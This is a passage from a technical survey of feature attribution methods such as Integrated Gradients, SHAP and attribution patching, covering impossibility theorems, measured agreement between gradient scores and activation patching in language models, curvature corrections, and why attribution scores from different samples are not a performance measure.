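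Moving the baseline into the neighbourhood of interest violates the theorem's second condition, but this helps only for features that still differ between the baseline and the input. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) considers medical data with a perfect counterfactual baseline, in effect the same patient without the disease. It proves that IG gives non-zero scores only to the features the disease altered. The other features score zero because of the choice of baseline, as black pixels do with a black baseline, so the analyst learns nothing from those zeros about how the model would respond if those features changed.

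### Later theorems about single explanations

Later work has mostly extended the result. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be for someone who already knows its prediction. They start with every function in a class that gives the observed prediction, then keep only those with the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set has a lower Rademacher complexity than the starting set. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels.

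IG scores always rule out some functions, because completeness requires the output at the baseline to equal $F(x)$ minus the sum of the scores. This is not enough to meet the definition, since the functions that remain may be just as flexible as before.

Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient at the input is not informative about the class of all differentiable functions, because it gives the slope at one point and the function can turn immediately afterwards. Switching from IG to the plain gradient therefore doesn't solve the problem. Gradients become informative when the functions in the class have small slopes and little curvature. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. An explanation can also become informative if it is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood.

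They expect many of these negative results to also apply to explanations that can be derived from the raw gradient. IG does not fit that description exactly, since it uses gradients at points far from the input. They also conclude that current explanations are "meaningless" for auditors unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's local stability. This warning is reasonable for an auditor who sees only a prediction and an explanation, but less so for one who can run the model.

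*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a linear attribution with one number per feature cannot represent some very simple functions that have just one group of correlated features. The paper contrasts this result with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which relies on functions with many linear pieces. It also proves a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features, so its criticism applies to scoring features individually.

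Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that no single attribution method can both provide recourse (always point to an available improvement) and be robust (small changes in the input never cause large changes in the scores). Their counterexamples include IG.

For example, suppose a model accepts anyone whose value is at least 1 or at most −1, and people can change their value by up to 1. Someone at 0.1 can only succeed by moving up, and someone at −0.1 only by moving down, so the score must be positive for the first and negative for the second. If the score is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. A score of zero means no recommended change, even though a change would work there. Fokkema and colleagues discuss returning several attributions as one way around this.

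### Rankings when features are collinear

The results so far concern explanations of a single model, while a 2026 theorem concerns rankings that are supposed to hold across many models. It applies to collinear features, which are correlated in the data, such as a loan applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio. A model may predict about equally well by relying on either one.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings by a feature's overall importance to a model, such as its average absolute SHAP value or the size of its IG scores. They define three properties:

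- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model in the class.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with IG's completeness.

The impossibility result relies on the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a collinear group, one model in the class gives the first more importance and another gives the second more. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model in the class, so it is not faithful to the model that gives the other feature more importance.

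Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the Rashomon property, but not that real models have that property. (They also describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is a mistake, since IG has both.)

Their argument for the Rashomon property depends on symmetry. If two features play the same role in the data and the training procedure treats them the same, retraining with another random seed is equally likely to rank either first. They claim that, for such training procedures, any positive correlation between the features is enough for the property to hold, but their simulations suggest that it isn't. When two features had equal effects on the outcome, pairs of retrained models disagreed about the order nearly half the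 time at every correlation tested. When the effects were 1.5 and 0.5, one experiment found no disagreement at any correlation. Another table reports 27% disagreement for the same effects at a correlation of 0.95, so it is unclear how large the gap between effects must be to prevent disagreement.

Instability seems common in practice. Caraker and colleagues report it in SHAP rankings of gradient-boosted decision trees for 68% of 77 public datasets. For neural networks, they claim the impossibility only when training makes one feature in each collinear group dominate.

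None of this prevents a faithful ranking of the features in one fixed network. Stability applies across models, and without that requirement an analyst can sort the features by importance. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal throughout the data, and two training runs produce the models $F = x_1$ and $F' = x_2$. With a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$, the IG scores are 1 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1 for the second, and each pair correctly describes its own model.

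Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which averages attributions over many retrained models and reports interchangeable features as tied. Here both averages are 1/2. They fairly summarize what training tends to produce, but they are wrong about $F$, where changing $x_2$ has no effect. Caraker and colleagues accept this trade-off because they distinguish explaining what a specific model learned from explaining what a class of models learns. Their theorem therefore places no limit on scoring the attention heads of a single released language model. It matters when someone uses one trained model's ranking to claim that other models trained on the same data rely on the same features.

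## How well the scores match interventions in language models

The impossibility theorems concern worst cases over a class of functions, so they don't establish how far the scores differ from intervention effects in trained networks. Researchers have measured this mostly in language models, by scoring a component, patching it and comparing the score with the effect of the patch.

Most of these comparisons test attribution patching, which uses a single gradient. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the clean prompt, $a'$ its activation on the other prompt, and $\delta = a' - a$ the difference. If $G$ gives the output metric as a function of this activation, the measured effect and its estimate are

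$$\Delta = G(a + \delta) - G(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla G(a)\cdot\delta$$

Attribution patching is IG with a single step, using the gradient at the clean activation, so its errors show how much IG must correct by averaging gradients along the path. These studies use activation patching as the ground truth, although *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found little consensus on how to do it. Noising and denoising can produce very different measured effects for the same head.

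### Early results with single gradients

In an early test on Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues compared attribution scores for SAE latents and error terms with the effects of interventions. Each intervention replaced one latent's value on the clean prompt with its value on the paired prompt. They report that single gradients estimated these effects accurately for most latents but underestimated them in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream (the running sum to which each layer adds its output). IG with ten steps was clearly more accurate there, so they used it to choose the latents for their circuits.

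The errors were in early layers, probably because a change there passes through all the later nonlinear layers before it reaches the output, so the slope is more likely to change.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two kinds of false negative in attribution patching, where a component has a real effect but a score near zero. The first comes from saturation, the problem that motivated IG. The second occurs when a component acts through several routes whose effects nearly cancel, so a small error in the estimate for one route can dominate the total.

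### Errors on the largest effects

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors in more detail, mainly for attention heads. They replaced one head's activation with its activation from a corrupted prompt and used the resulting change in the log-probability of the correct next token as the reference. Against this reference, they compared single gradients with ten-step IG on the path that changes only that head's activation.

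The main measure is the top-5 relative error, which is the average absolute error of the scores for the five heads with the largest measured effects, divided by the range of measured effects. If the effects range from −0.2 to 0.8 and the five absolute errors average 0.1, the top-5 relative error is 10%.

| Model and task | Single gradient | Ten-step IG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.07% | 3.30% |
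| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect objects | 14.80% | 3.16% |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect objects | 16.53% | 6.63% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.34% | 17.26% |
| GPT-2, comparing years | 44.06% | 32.98% |
| Pythia-410M, comparing years | 35.68% | 24.62% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.57% | 31.95% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 63.91% |

IG had a lower error in all nine cases, but by widely varying amounts. It removed about 80% of the error for GPT-2 on indirect objects, 20% for Gemma-2-2B on facts, and only 7% for Pythia-410M on facts. Zhang and Wang also corrupted the prompts differently across tasks, swapping names in the indirect-object sentences but replacing one token with a random one for facts and years.

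The choice of error measure also matters. On factual prompts in Pythia-410M, a single gradient had a median relative error of only 4.1% across all heads. This figure and the 68.65% in the table have different denominators, but the contrast is still a reason for caution, because people usually want to explain the heads with the largest effects.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang trace the error of a single gradient to curvature. By Taylor's theorem,

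$$\Delta = \nabla G(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $G$ at $a$. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term. Their correction adds the curvature term $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. Software can get $H\delta$ by differentiating $\nabla G\cdot\delta$ once more, without ever building the matrix, so the corrected estimate costs about three times as much as a single gradient.

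Suppose $G(a) = a + 0.3a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 0 to 1. The true effect is 1.3. The gradient at 0 gives an estimate of 1, and the curvature term adds the missing 0.3. For $G(a) = a + a^3$, the true effect is 2, but the second derivative at 0 is 0, so the corrected estimate stays at 1.

The same curvature term gives a reliability score,

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}$$

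which is the size of the correction relative to the estimate. It is 0.3 in the quadratic example and 0 in the cubic one, even though the cubic estimate is only half the true effect. A value near 1 means that curvature could cancel the estimate or change it just as much in the other direction. When the curvature itself changes slowly along the path, $\tilde R$ is close to the true error as a fraction of the estimate.

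Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. Its rank correlation with the actual relative error was 0.48. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. But only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

The recommended procedure is to score every component with a single gradient, flag the unreliable estimates and correct only those. This saves little computation with the basic correction, because computing $\tilde R$, the score used for flagging, already requires the curvature term that the correction adds. $\tilde R$ is more useful for deciding which components to patch exactly.

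The correction helped considerably in some cases. In GPT-2, head L4H11 has the seventh-largest effect on the indirect-object task, 0.765, but its single-gradient score of 0.174 ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. The correction raised the head's score to 0.404 and its rank to 12th, but still missed almost half its effect.

On Pythia-410M's indirect-object prompts, however, the correction overshot and raised the top-5 error from 22.34% to 47.48%. The activations differ so much between prompts that the curvature at the starting point poorly predicts the curvature along the rest of the path. Zhang and Wang therefore divide the patch into $K$ smaller steps and correct each one, which shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$. Five steps reduced the error to 18.03%. For Llama-3.1-8B on indirect objects, the error fell from 19.78% with a single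 gradient to 8.42% with one corrected step and 3.54% with five.

Zhang and Wang define the correction for a component that moves alone, but to save computation they describe moving all the components at once and reading each one's correction off the combined product $H\delta$. That product also contains interactions with the other components. For example, suppose the function is $x_1x_2$ and the clean input $(1,1)$ is replaced with $(0,0)$. The single gradient gives −1 for each feature, which is exactly the effect of replacing that feature alone. Moving both features together adds a correction of 1/2 to each. The result, −1/2, has the same size as the IG score but is wrong as an estimate of the separate effect. Interactions may be weaker in real networks, but anyone who wants separate effects should still calculate each component's correction separately.

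The other detail is their claim that the error comes mainly from the network downstream, not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. For a neuron with input $z$ and output $h = f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2G}{dz^2} = \frac{d^2G}{dh^2}\,f'(z)^2 + \frac{dG}{dh}\,f''(z)$$

Zhang and Wang compared the total curvature with $f''(z)$ alone and found almost no correlation. But $f''(z)$ has to be multiplied by $dG/dh$, which varies in size and sign between neurons, so the correlation could be near zero even if the neuron's own nonlinearity caused all the error.

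Other measurements suggest that the neuron's nonlinearity causes most of the error. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error of a single gradient was 35.4% for neurons scored before the nonlinearity and 6.2% for neurons scored after it. Patching in a neuron's value from another prompt has the same effect at either point, so the difference must come from the nonlinearity. Scoring the neuron's output instead of its input is a much simpler fix than using a second derivative.

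### Error that more steps do not remove

If only one head's activation changes, the exact integral equals the patching effect, so any error in ten-step IG should come from using only ten steps. For a quadratic function, summing the slopes at ten evenly spaced points, starting from the clean activation, leaves exactly one tenth of the single-gradient error. A tenfold reduction would take the error for GPT-2 on indirect objects from 18.07% to about 1.8%, and ten-step IG reduced it to 3.30%. It would take the error for Gemma-2-2B on facts from 51.71% to about 5%, but ten-step IG reduced it only to 40.57%.

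In Zhang and Wang's tests, using more steps did not reduce the error. For Pythia-410M on indirect objects, the error was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35. On facts, their five-step curvature correction gave estimates close to those from IG, and both differed from the measured effect. The correction's error, almost the same as IG's, was 40.66% for Gemma-2-2B and 64.41% for Pythia-410M.

Zhang and Wang treat per-head IG as the upper limit on accuracy, but they don't explain why so much error remains. Too few integration steps can't be the main reason. The code may patch a slightly different quantity from the one it integrates, for example at different token positions. Numerical precision could also be the cause, since they kept gradients in 32-bit arithmetic but used mixed precision elsewhere. Until someone checks, the 40% and 64% figures are better treated as unexplained disagreements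 between two calculations than as IG's own error.

### SAE latents: size and sign

Zhang and Wang also tested single gradients on SAE latents in two residual-stream layers of GPT-2 small, with about 2,500 latents in each. They used 50 indirect-object prompts and compared the scores with the effects of patching each latent. The correlation was 0.9999 in layer 5 and 0.9996 in layer 9. Their curvature correction reduced the mean absolute error by 81.5% and 85.5%, respectively. They did not test IG on latents.

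The fit may be good partly because patching a single latent moves the activation only a short distance. The leading error term grows with the square of that distance, while the estimate grows in proportion to it, so halving the distance halves the relative error. When Zhang and Wang patched the whole residual stream of Pythia-410M, a much bigger change, the median error was 45.4%.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared two ways of predicting the effect of setting one latent to zero. One uses a single gradient, and the other uses a linear probe, a regression that fits the output to the latent's activation across natural prompts. They tested both on one sparse autoencoder each for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

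| Model | Gradient predicts the right sign | Probe predicts the right sign | Reduction in mean absolute error, gradient against probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 30.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 11.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 30.0% |

The sign percentages leave out ablations that had no effect and count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts zero change for a latent that is active only on earlier tokens. This explains how it could score below 50% without usually predicting the opposite sign.

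Even when a probe gives a prediction, it measures association. Suppose two latents always have the same value and the output depends only on the second. Changing the first latent has no effect on the output, and the gradient with respect to it is correctly zero, but a regression on that latent alone gives a strong slope.

The gradient predicted the signs of the effects better than their sizes. Its mean absolute error was still 70 to 89% of the probe's. A few ablations with large effects could account for much of that average, but it shows that a method can get the sign right more than nine times in ten and still make substantial errors in size.

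Guo and colleagues also steered the models by adding a small multiple of a latent's direction to the activation. In every model, the median ratio of the measured rate of change to the gradient was between 1.000 and 1.001. This is reassuring but expected, since a gradient is by definition the rate of change for a very small step.

When the step matched the latent's highest observed activation, the gradient still had the right sign for nearly all latents. At five times that size, the measured rate of change differed from the gradient by more than half the gradient's value in most cases. A score that is accurate for small steering steps can therefore be inaccurate for large steps on the same latent.

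### Ranking and circuits

Single gradients can rank components reasonably well even when they get the sizes wrong. Zhang and Wang ranked heads by average absolute score and measured the ranking with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when every pair of heads is in the right order and 0 when half the pairs are. For Gemma-2-2B on facts, the correlation was 0.72, so about 86% of pairs were in the right order, despite a top-5 size error of 51.71%. For Pythia-410M on indirect objects, the size error was 22.34%, but the correlation was only 0.35.

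The curvature correction barely changed these overall rankings but made more difference at the top. For GPT-2 comparing years, the five heads with the highest single-gradient scores included 70.1% of the true top five on average. The figure was 73.0% with ten-step IG and 83.2% with the five-step correction.

Guo and colleagues found that the gradient had a similar advantage over probes in identifying the latent with the largest steering response. Across 28 groups of candidate latents, the gradient ranked that latent first in 16 groups, the probe coefficient in one, and a more elaborate statistical measure of feature importance in three.

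All these tests score one component at a time. Zhang and Wang also tested scores for the connections between components. They used MIB, a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods, to compare EAP-IG with its single-gradient version, edge attribution patching (EAP). MIB builds circuits of different sizes from the highest-scoring connections and measures how the model behaves when only the circuit is intact.

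On MIB's measure of how much performance the circuits recover, EAP-IG beat EAP in all six combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 on indirect objects, the score rose from 1.19 with EAP to 1.83 with EAP-IG. (Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit without harmful connections can outperform the full model.) MIB also measures how far the circuits' behaviour departs from the full model's. On this measure, EAP-IG did better than EAP in GPT-2 and both Qwen2.5-0.5B tasks, but worse in all three Gemma-2-2B tasks. The integral therefore helped to find connections that support good performance, but helped less consistently to find circuits that behave like the full model.

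MIB uses the scores only to choose connections. Doubling every score would leave its results unchanged, so MIB can't show whether the scores are calibrated. The choice of connections may also be unstable. In a 2026 variance analysis of EAP-IG, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet found instability when the prompts or the method's settings varied. A circuit from one set of prompts may therefore need checking on another set before anyone interprets its connections.

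### Two robot models

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found that agreement between scores and interventions can also depend heavily on the model. They studied two robot controllers built on vision-language models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They corrupted the instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right", and then replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with its value from the run with the correct instruction. They used the error in the predicted movement as the output metric and computed the scores from a single gradient on the corrupted run.

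The correlation between scores and patching effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rank correlations were 0.972 and 0.097, so the scores for π0.5 poorly predicted the order of the effects as well as their size.

Some of the worst errors in π0.5 came from prompts that reversed directions. At four layers, the scores were slightly positive (0.0002 to 0.0013), while the measured effects were strongly negative (about −0.05 to −0.35). Leaving out these prompts raised the rank correlation to 0.251 but hardly changed the ordinary correlation, so they accounted for only part of the mismatch.

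Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the later layers, which would fit the large errors they saw in early layers. They did not test IG, so it is unclear whether averaging gradients would have helped. Restoring a layer's whole attention output is also a much bigger intervention than changing one SAE latent. But the scores matched the effects of the same kind of intervention well in GR00T N1.7, so success in one model is weak evidence about another.

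### Correcting scores with a few exact measurements

Patching a small sample of components can improve the scores of the rest. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) started from single-gradient scores and noticed that many of the errors on a given prompt have the same sign. If most scores are too low by a similar amount, researchers can measure that amount on a few components and use it to correct the others.

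For each prompt, they measured 256 neurons per layer exactly. Some were a sample spread evenly across high and low scores, and the rest were the neurons with the largest scores. They added the median error from the evenly spread sample to the score of every unmeasured neuron.

The sample used to estimate the shift has to include ordinary neurons. Suppose the highest-scoring neuron has an effect of 1.2 and a score of 0.9, so its score is 0.3 too low, while most other scores are about 0.03 too low. Adding 0.03 to the unmeasured scores improves them, but adding 0.3 makes them far worse. Zhang and colleagues found that estimating the shift from the highest-scoring neurons instead of a representative sample increased the error in eight of nine settings.

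In Gemma-2-9B, the method had 17 to 26% less error than using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest scores. Its total absolute error was about 1% of the total absolute effect in all three tasks. At the settings tested, it was also more accurate than applying IG to one neuron at a time. The gains held in Qwen3-32B, where 256 neurons are only about 1% of a layer.

They also tried to correct estimates of each attention head's average effect over many prompts. They measured each head's effect on some calibration prompts, then added the average error of its scores there to its average score on new prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error by 75 to 79% in two Qwen models. Using the calibration measurements directly as the estimate gave 6 to 15 times more error than using them to correct the scores, so a score's error can be more stable across prompts than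 the effect itself.

On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the correction raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to biased sampling. They had measured each head mostly on prompts where its score was large, and its errors there were not representative of its errors elsewhere. A correction improves an average only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the true average error. Sampling prompts at random would reduce this bias but use more of the measurements on heads with little effect.

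None of these studies reports a calibration slope among its main results. Correlations, median ratios and average errors each measure part of the agreement between scores and effects, but even a correlation of 0.9999 does not determine the slope. Zhang and colleagues come closest to a calibration. They add the same amount to every score, which corrects the intercept of the line of effect against score but assumes that the slope is one. Their framework also allows a linear regression instead of the constant shift, so one could estimate the slope from the same kind of representative sample.

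## Why scores from different samples are not a performance measure

The measurements above compare a score with an intervention on the same prompt, but people also compare scores across prompts. Suppose a model judges whether reviews are positive, and one of its SAE latents has an average score of 0.4 on film reviews and 0.1 on restaurant reviews. These averages show that the latent works better on film reviews only if the scores share a scale and a higher score on that scale means better performance. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

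### Do the scores share a scale?

A logistic model turns a sum of evidence, the logit, into a probability with the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Take $F = \sigma(x_1 + x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, where the output is 0.5. The slopes in the two features are equal everywhere, so IG divides the change in output in proportion to the features' values:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \frac{x_1}{x_1 + x_2}\Big[\sigma(x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac12\Big]$$

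The table keeps $x_1$ at 2 and varies only $x_2$.

| $x_2$ | Output | Logit contribution of $x_1$ | IG score of $x_1$ | Removal effect of $x_1$ | Attribution share of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.9 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.395 | about 2,000% |
| 0 | 0.881 | 2 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 2 | 0.166 | 0.016 | 33% |

The model treats $x_1$ identically in all three rows, but its score in the last row is less than half its score in the middle row, because $x_2$ has raised the probability close to its maximum. The removal effect equals the score in the middle row but is less than a tenth of the score in the last row, so no single factor converts these scores into removal effects.

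Scoring the logit instead of the probability gives $x_1$ a score of 2 in every row, which solves the problem for this model. With three or more classes, a single logit has no fixed meaning, because adding 3 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Using the difference between two logits avoids this. Even then, equal contributions to the logit can have very unequal removal effects, as the table shows.

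Using different models further complicates the comparison. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* computes attribution scores for the log-odds of a logistic regression and the pre-sigmoid logit of a small neural network. It compares only rankings within each model, on the grounds that the two outputs have different scales. Both outputs are log-odds, but the caution is still sensible because one model may produce much larger logits than the other for the same data.

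Converting scores to attribution shares doesn't make them comparable across samples. Each score is divided by the sum of the scores on its own sample, so the shares add up to 100%. But the share of $x_1$ still falls from 100% to 33% in the table, and at $x_2 = -1.9$ it is about 2,000%, because the scores of 0.500 and −0.475 nearly cancel and leave a total of only 0.025. At $x_2 = -2$ the total is zero and the share is undefined. At $x_2 = -2.1$ the share is about −2,000%, although the score itself is still 0.500. One such sample can dominate an average, as in the table, where the mean of the three shares is about 711%.

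*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) suggests this kind of normalization as one way to combine scores across images. The paper's method scores the differences between an image and an altered version that changes the prediction. Because some alterations raise the prediction and others lower it, the paper recommends weighting the scores by the direction of the change.

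Dividing by the sum of absolute scores keeps every share between −100% and 100%. The shares of $x_1$ are then 51%, 100% and 33%, so they still depend on $x_2$. They also depend on features whose scores cancel. A feature that scores 1 on its own has a share of 100%. Adding two features that score 5 and −5 lowers that share to 9%, although the total is still 1.

Scores from different samples may also have different baselines. Suppose a model's logit difference on a prompt is 3. If the baseline prompt swaps the two names and gives −3, the scores sum to 6. If it uses unrelated names and gives 0, they sum to 3. The model's output on the original prompt is the same in both cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that attributions have meaning only relative to choices such as the reference point and the path, and that studies should report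 these choices.

Text length also affects comparisons between samples. When a probability rises by 0.6 in total, the average score per token is 0.06 in a ten-token text and 0.006 in a hundred-token text. Adding up absolute scores produces the opposite bias. If numerical error adds 0.01 of noise to every token's score, with random signs, the noise largely cancels in the ordinary sum but can add 0.1 to the absolute sum for the short text and 1 for the long one.

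### The scores contain no label

Even if all these choices match and the scores share a scale, the second premise still fails because the IG formula includes the model, the input and the baseline, but not the correct answer.

Suppose two patients have the same feature values, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$, but only one has the disease. The logistic model gives each a disease probability of 0.881, and $x_1$ scores 0.381 for both. Any rule that infers performance from the scores must give the same result for both predictions, so it will be wrong about one of them.

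The same thing happens in regression. If the true outcome is $x_1$ plus random noise and the model predicts $x_1$, a sample with $x_1 = 3$ scores 3 and a sample with $x_1 = 0.1$ scores 0.1 against a zero baseline. The expected error is the same for both if the noise has the same spread.

Models that perform equally well can also have different attribution scores. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons and found that the attributions of models with equivalent predictions often disagree when the models belong to different classes, such as decision trees and linear models. When every model was trained on the same split of the data, attributions within a class correlated perfectly. The pattern is less clear for neural networks, whose attributions also varied within the class.

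An analyst can take the label into account by attributing the probability of the correct class. For the healthy patient, this reverses the sign, and $x_1$ scores −0.381. The sum of the scores then shows whether the features moved the model towards the correct class, relative to the baseline, but not whether the model predicted that class. If the correct class has probability 0.1 at the baseline and 0.4 at the input, the scores sum to 0.3, but the model may still predict another class with probability 0.6.

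This kind of metric is useful for studying a known failure. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) attributes the difference between the token a language model wrongly produced and an alternative, such as a comma after "halls" instead of "and". The paper used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network by fixed rules. It then perturbed tokens in 60 failures from four benchmarks and counted the changes needed to fix the output. Two versions of the method needed 1.7 and 2.0 tokens on average. The test compares each attribution with an intervention on the same failed sample, so the scores don't need to be comparable across samples.

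### Confidence as a confounder

Analysts often look for features that score higher on correct predictions than on wrong ones. But models usually assign a higher probability to the predicted class when the prediction is correct.

Suppose a model's baseline output is 0.5, and its confidence averages 0.95 on correct predictions and 0.70 on wrong ones. By completeness, the scores for the predicted class sum to 0.45 on average in the first group and 0.20 in the second. At least one feature must therefore have a higher average score in the first group, whatever the reason for the difference in confidence.

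Suppose the logistic model's predictions are correct at $(2,2)$ and wrong at $(0.5,0.5)$. At both points, $x_1$ supplies exactly half of the logit, and removing it leaves the predicted class unchanged. Yet its score is 0.241 at $(2,2)$ and 0.116 at $(0.5,0.5)$. The score is higher at $(2,2)$ because the evidence there is stronger overall, which also raises the model's confidence. The difference therefore doesn't show that $x_1$ is twice as useful when the model is right.

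Dividing the scores by confidence doesn't fix this, because the bias doesn't always go in the same direction. In the earlier table, the score of $x_1$ fell from 0.500 to 0.166 as confidence rose from 0.525 to 0.998. Whether a feature's score rises or falls depends on whether the extra confidence comes from that feature or from others that saturate the output.

It is better to compare right and wrong predictions that have the same predicted class, confidence and baseline output, because their scores sum to the same total. Any difference between the two groups is then in how IG divided that total among the features, which may give a clue about the source of the errors. But a higher score for a feature doesn't show that the feature improved the predictions.

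Comparisons of one feature across versions of a model have a similar problem. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied how features for subject–verb agreement develop during training. They used crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but learn one shared set of features for several checkpoints (saved versions of a model). Their metric is the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one, so it includes the label. They used IG to estimate the effect of setting each feature to zero, and turned the estimates for two checkpoints into a ratio:

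$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i^{(2)}|}{|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i^{(1)}| + |\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i^{(2)}|}$$

With three checkpoints, each gets its own share. In Pythia-1B, one feature that detects the word piece "man" has a share of 0.52 after 1 billion training tokens, 0.01 after 4 billion and 0.46 after 286 billion.

These ratios help trace when a feature matters most, but they discard the size and sign of its effects. Effects of 0.001 and 0.003 give the same ratio, 0.75, as effects of 1 and 3. Bayazit and colleagues limit this problem by selecting the ten features with the largest estimated effects at each checkpoint. The ratio also changes with the model's confidence. If all the log-probability differences doubled between two checkpoints, every feature with a nonzero effect would get a ratio of 0.67, although no effect had grown relative to the others. The researchers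 check their ratios by ablating features, and a claim about performance requires this kind of check.

### Attributing the loss

The best case for treating attribution as a performance measure comes from attributing the loss, the penalty for a wrong or uncertain prediction. The loss is commonly $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. It depends on the label, and by completeness the scores sum to the loss at the input minus the loss at the baseline. Averaged over a dataset, the scores divide the model's improvement over its baseline predictions among the features. A negative score attributes a reduction in loss to the feature.

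(IG can't do the same for accuracy. A prediction is either right or wrong, so accuracy jumps at the decision boundary and has slope zero everywhere else. The slopes miss the jump, and so would the scores.)

For the logistic model at $(2,4)$, the probability scores are identical whichever label is correct, but the loss scores differ:

| True label | Loss at baseline | Loss at input | Loss score of $x_1$ | Loss score of $x_2$ | Removal effect of $x_1$ on the loss |
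|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.002 | −0.230 | −0.460 | −0.016 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 6.002 | 1.770 | 3.540 | 1.984 |

The totals are real changes in performance, but IG's path still determines how they are divided among features. In the first row, $x_1$ gets credit for reducing the loss by 0.230, whereas removing it would raise the loss by only 0.016. These numbers differ because the features interact in their effect on the loss, as they do in their effect on the probability.

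Loss scores also depend on how far the loss can fall from its baseline value. A perfect prediction reduces the loss by 0.69 if the baseline already gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, but by 4.61 if the baseline probability is 0.01. Features can therefore score higher on samples with unusual answers even if the final prediction is equally good.

Loss attribution can nonetheless reveal problems that output attribution hides. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) tested this using DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, on a model that predicts mortality from NHANES, a large American health survey. The model was trained on data from 1999–2008 and tested on data from 2009–2014. For part of the test data, the experimenters converted body weight from kilograms to pounds without changing the model. Output attributions for weight kept roughly the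 same shape as in training, so the error was easy to miss. Loss attributions exposed the error among people who died, for whom the inflated weights led to many wrong predictions. They didn't clearly expose it among survivors, because the model associated higher weight with lower mortality, so the inflated values made its correct predictions more confident.

Blood lead showed a similar pattern without any tampering. Its output attributions looked alike in the training and test data, but its loss attributions were much higher in the test data. When the experimenters ablated blood lead in the top ten samples by loss in each set, performance changed more in the test set. Ten extreme samples are a small basis for a general claim, but a broader test gives stronger support. Removing the features with positive loss scores lowered the average loss, while removing features by output score did not.

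Even Shapley methods divide the loss differently depending on how they define credit. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) splits the classification error of a model that predicts shortness of breath, using variables for smoking, cancer and an X-ray. The true outcome also counts as a variable that can receive credit. The model, sample and error stay the same while the definition of credit changes. The X-ray gets 0.0072 of the error when the method scores statistical association and nothing when it scores causes. Smoking gets more credit under the causal version than under the associational one, and more still when only direct effects count.

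### From samples to a dataset

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), Koenen and Wright trained networks on artificial data in which they knew every feature's true effect. Each outcome was a sum of single-feature effects plus noise. For each feature, they correlated the attribution scores with the true effects across 1,000 test samples. With feature means as the baseline, IG scores followed the true effects closely, including curved and discontinuous ones.

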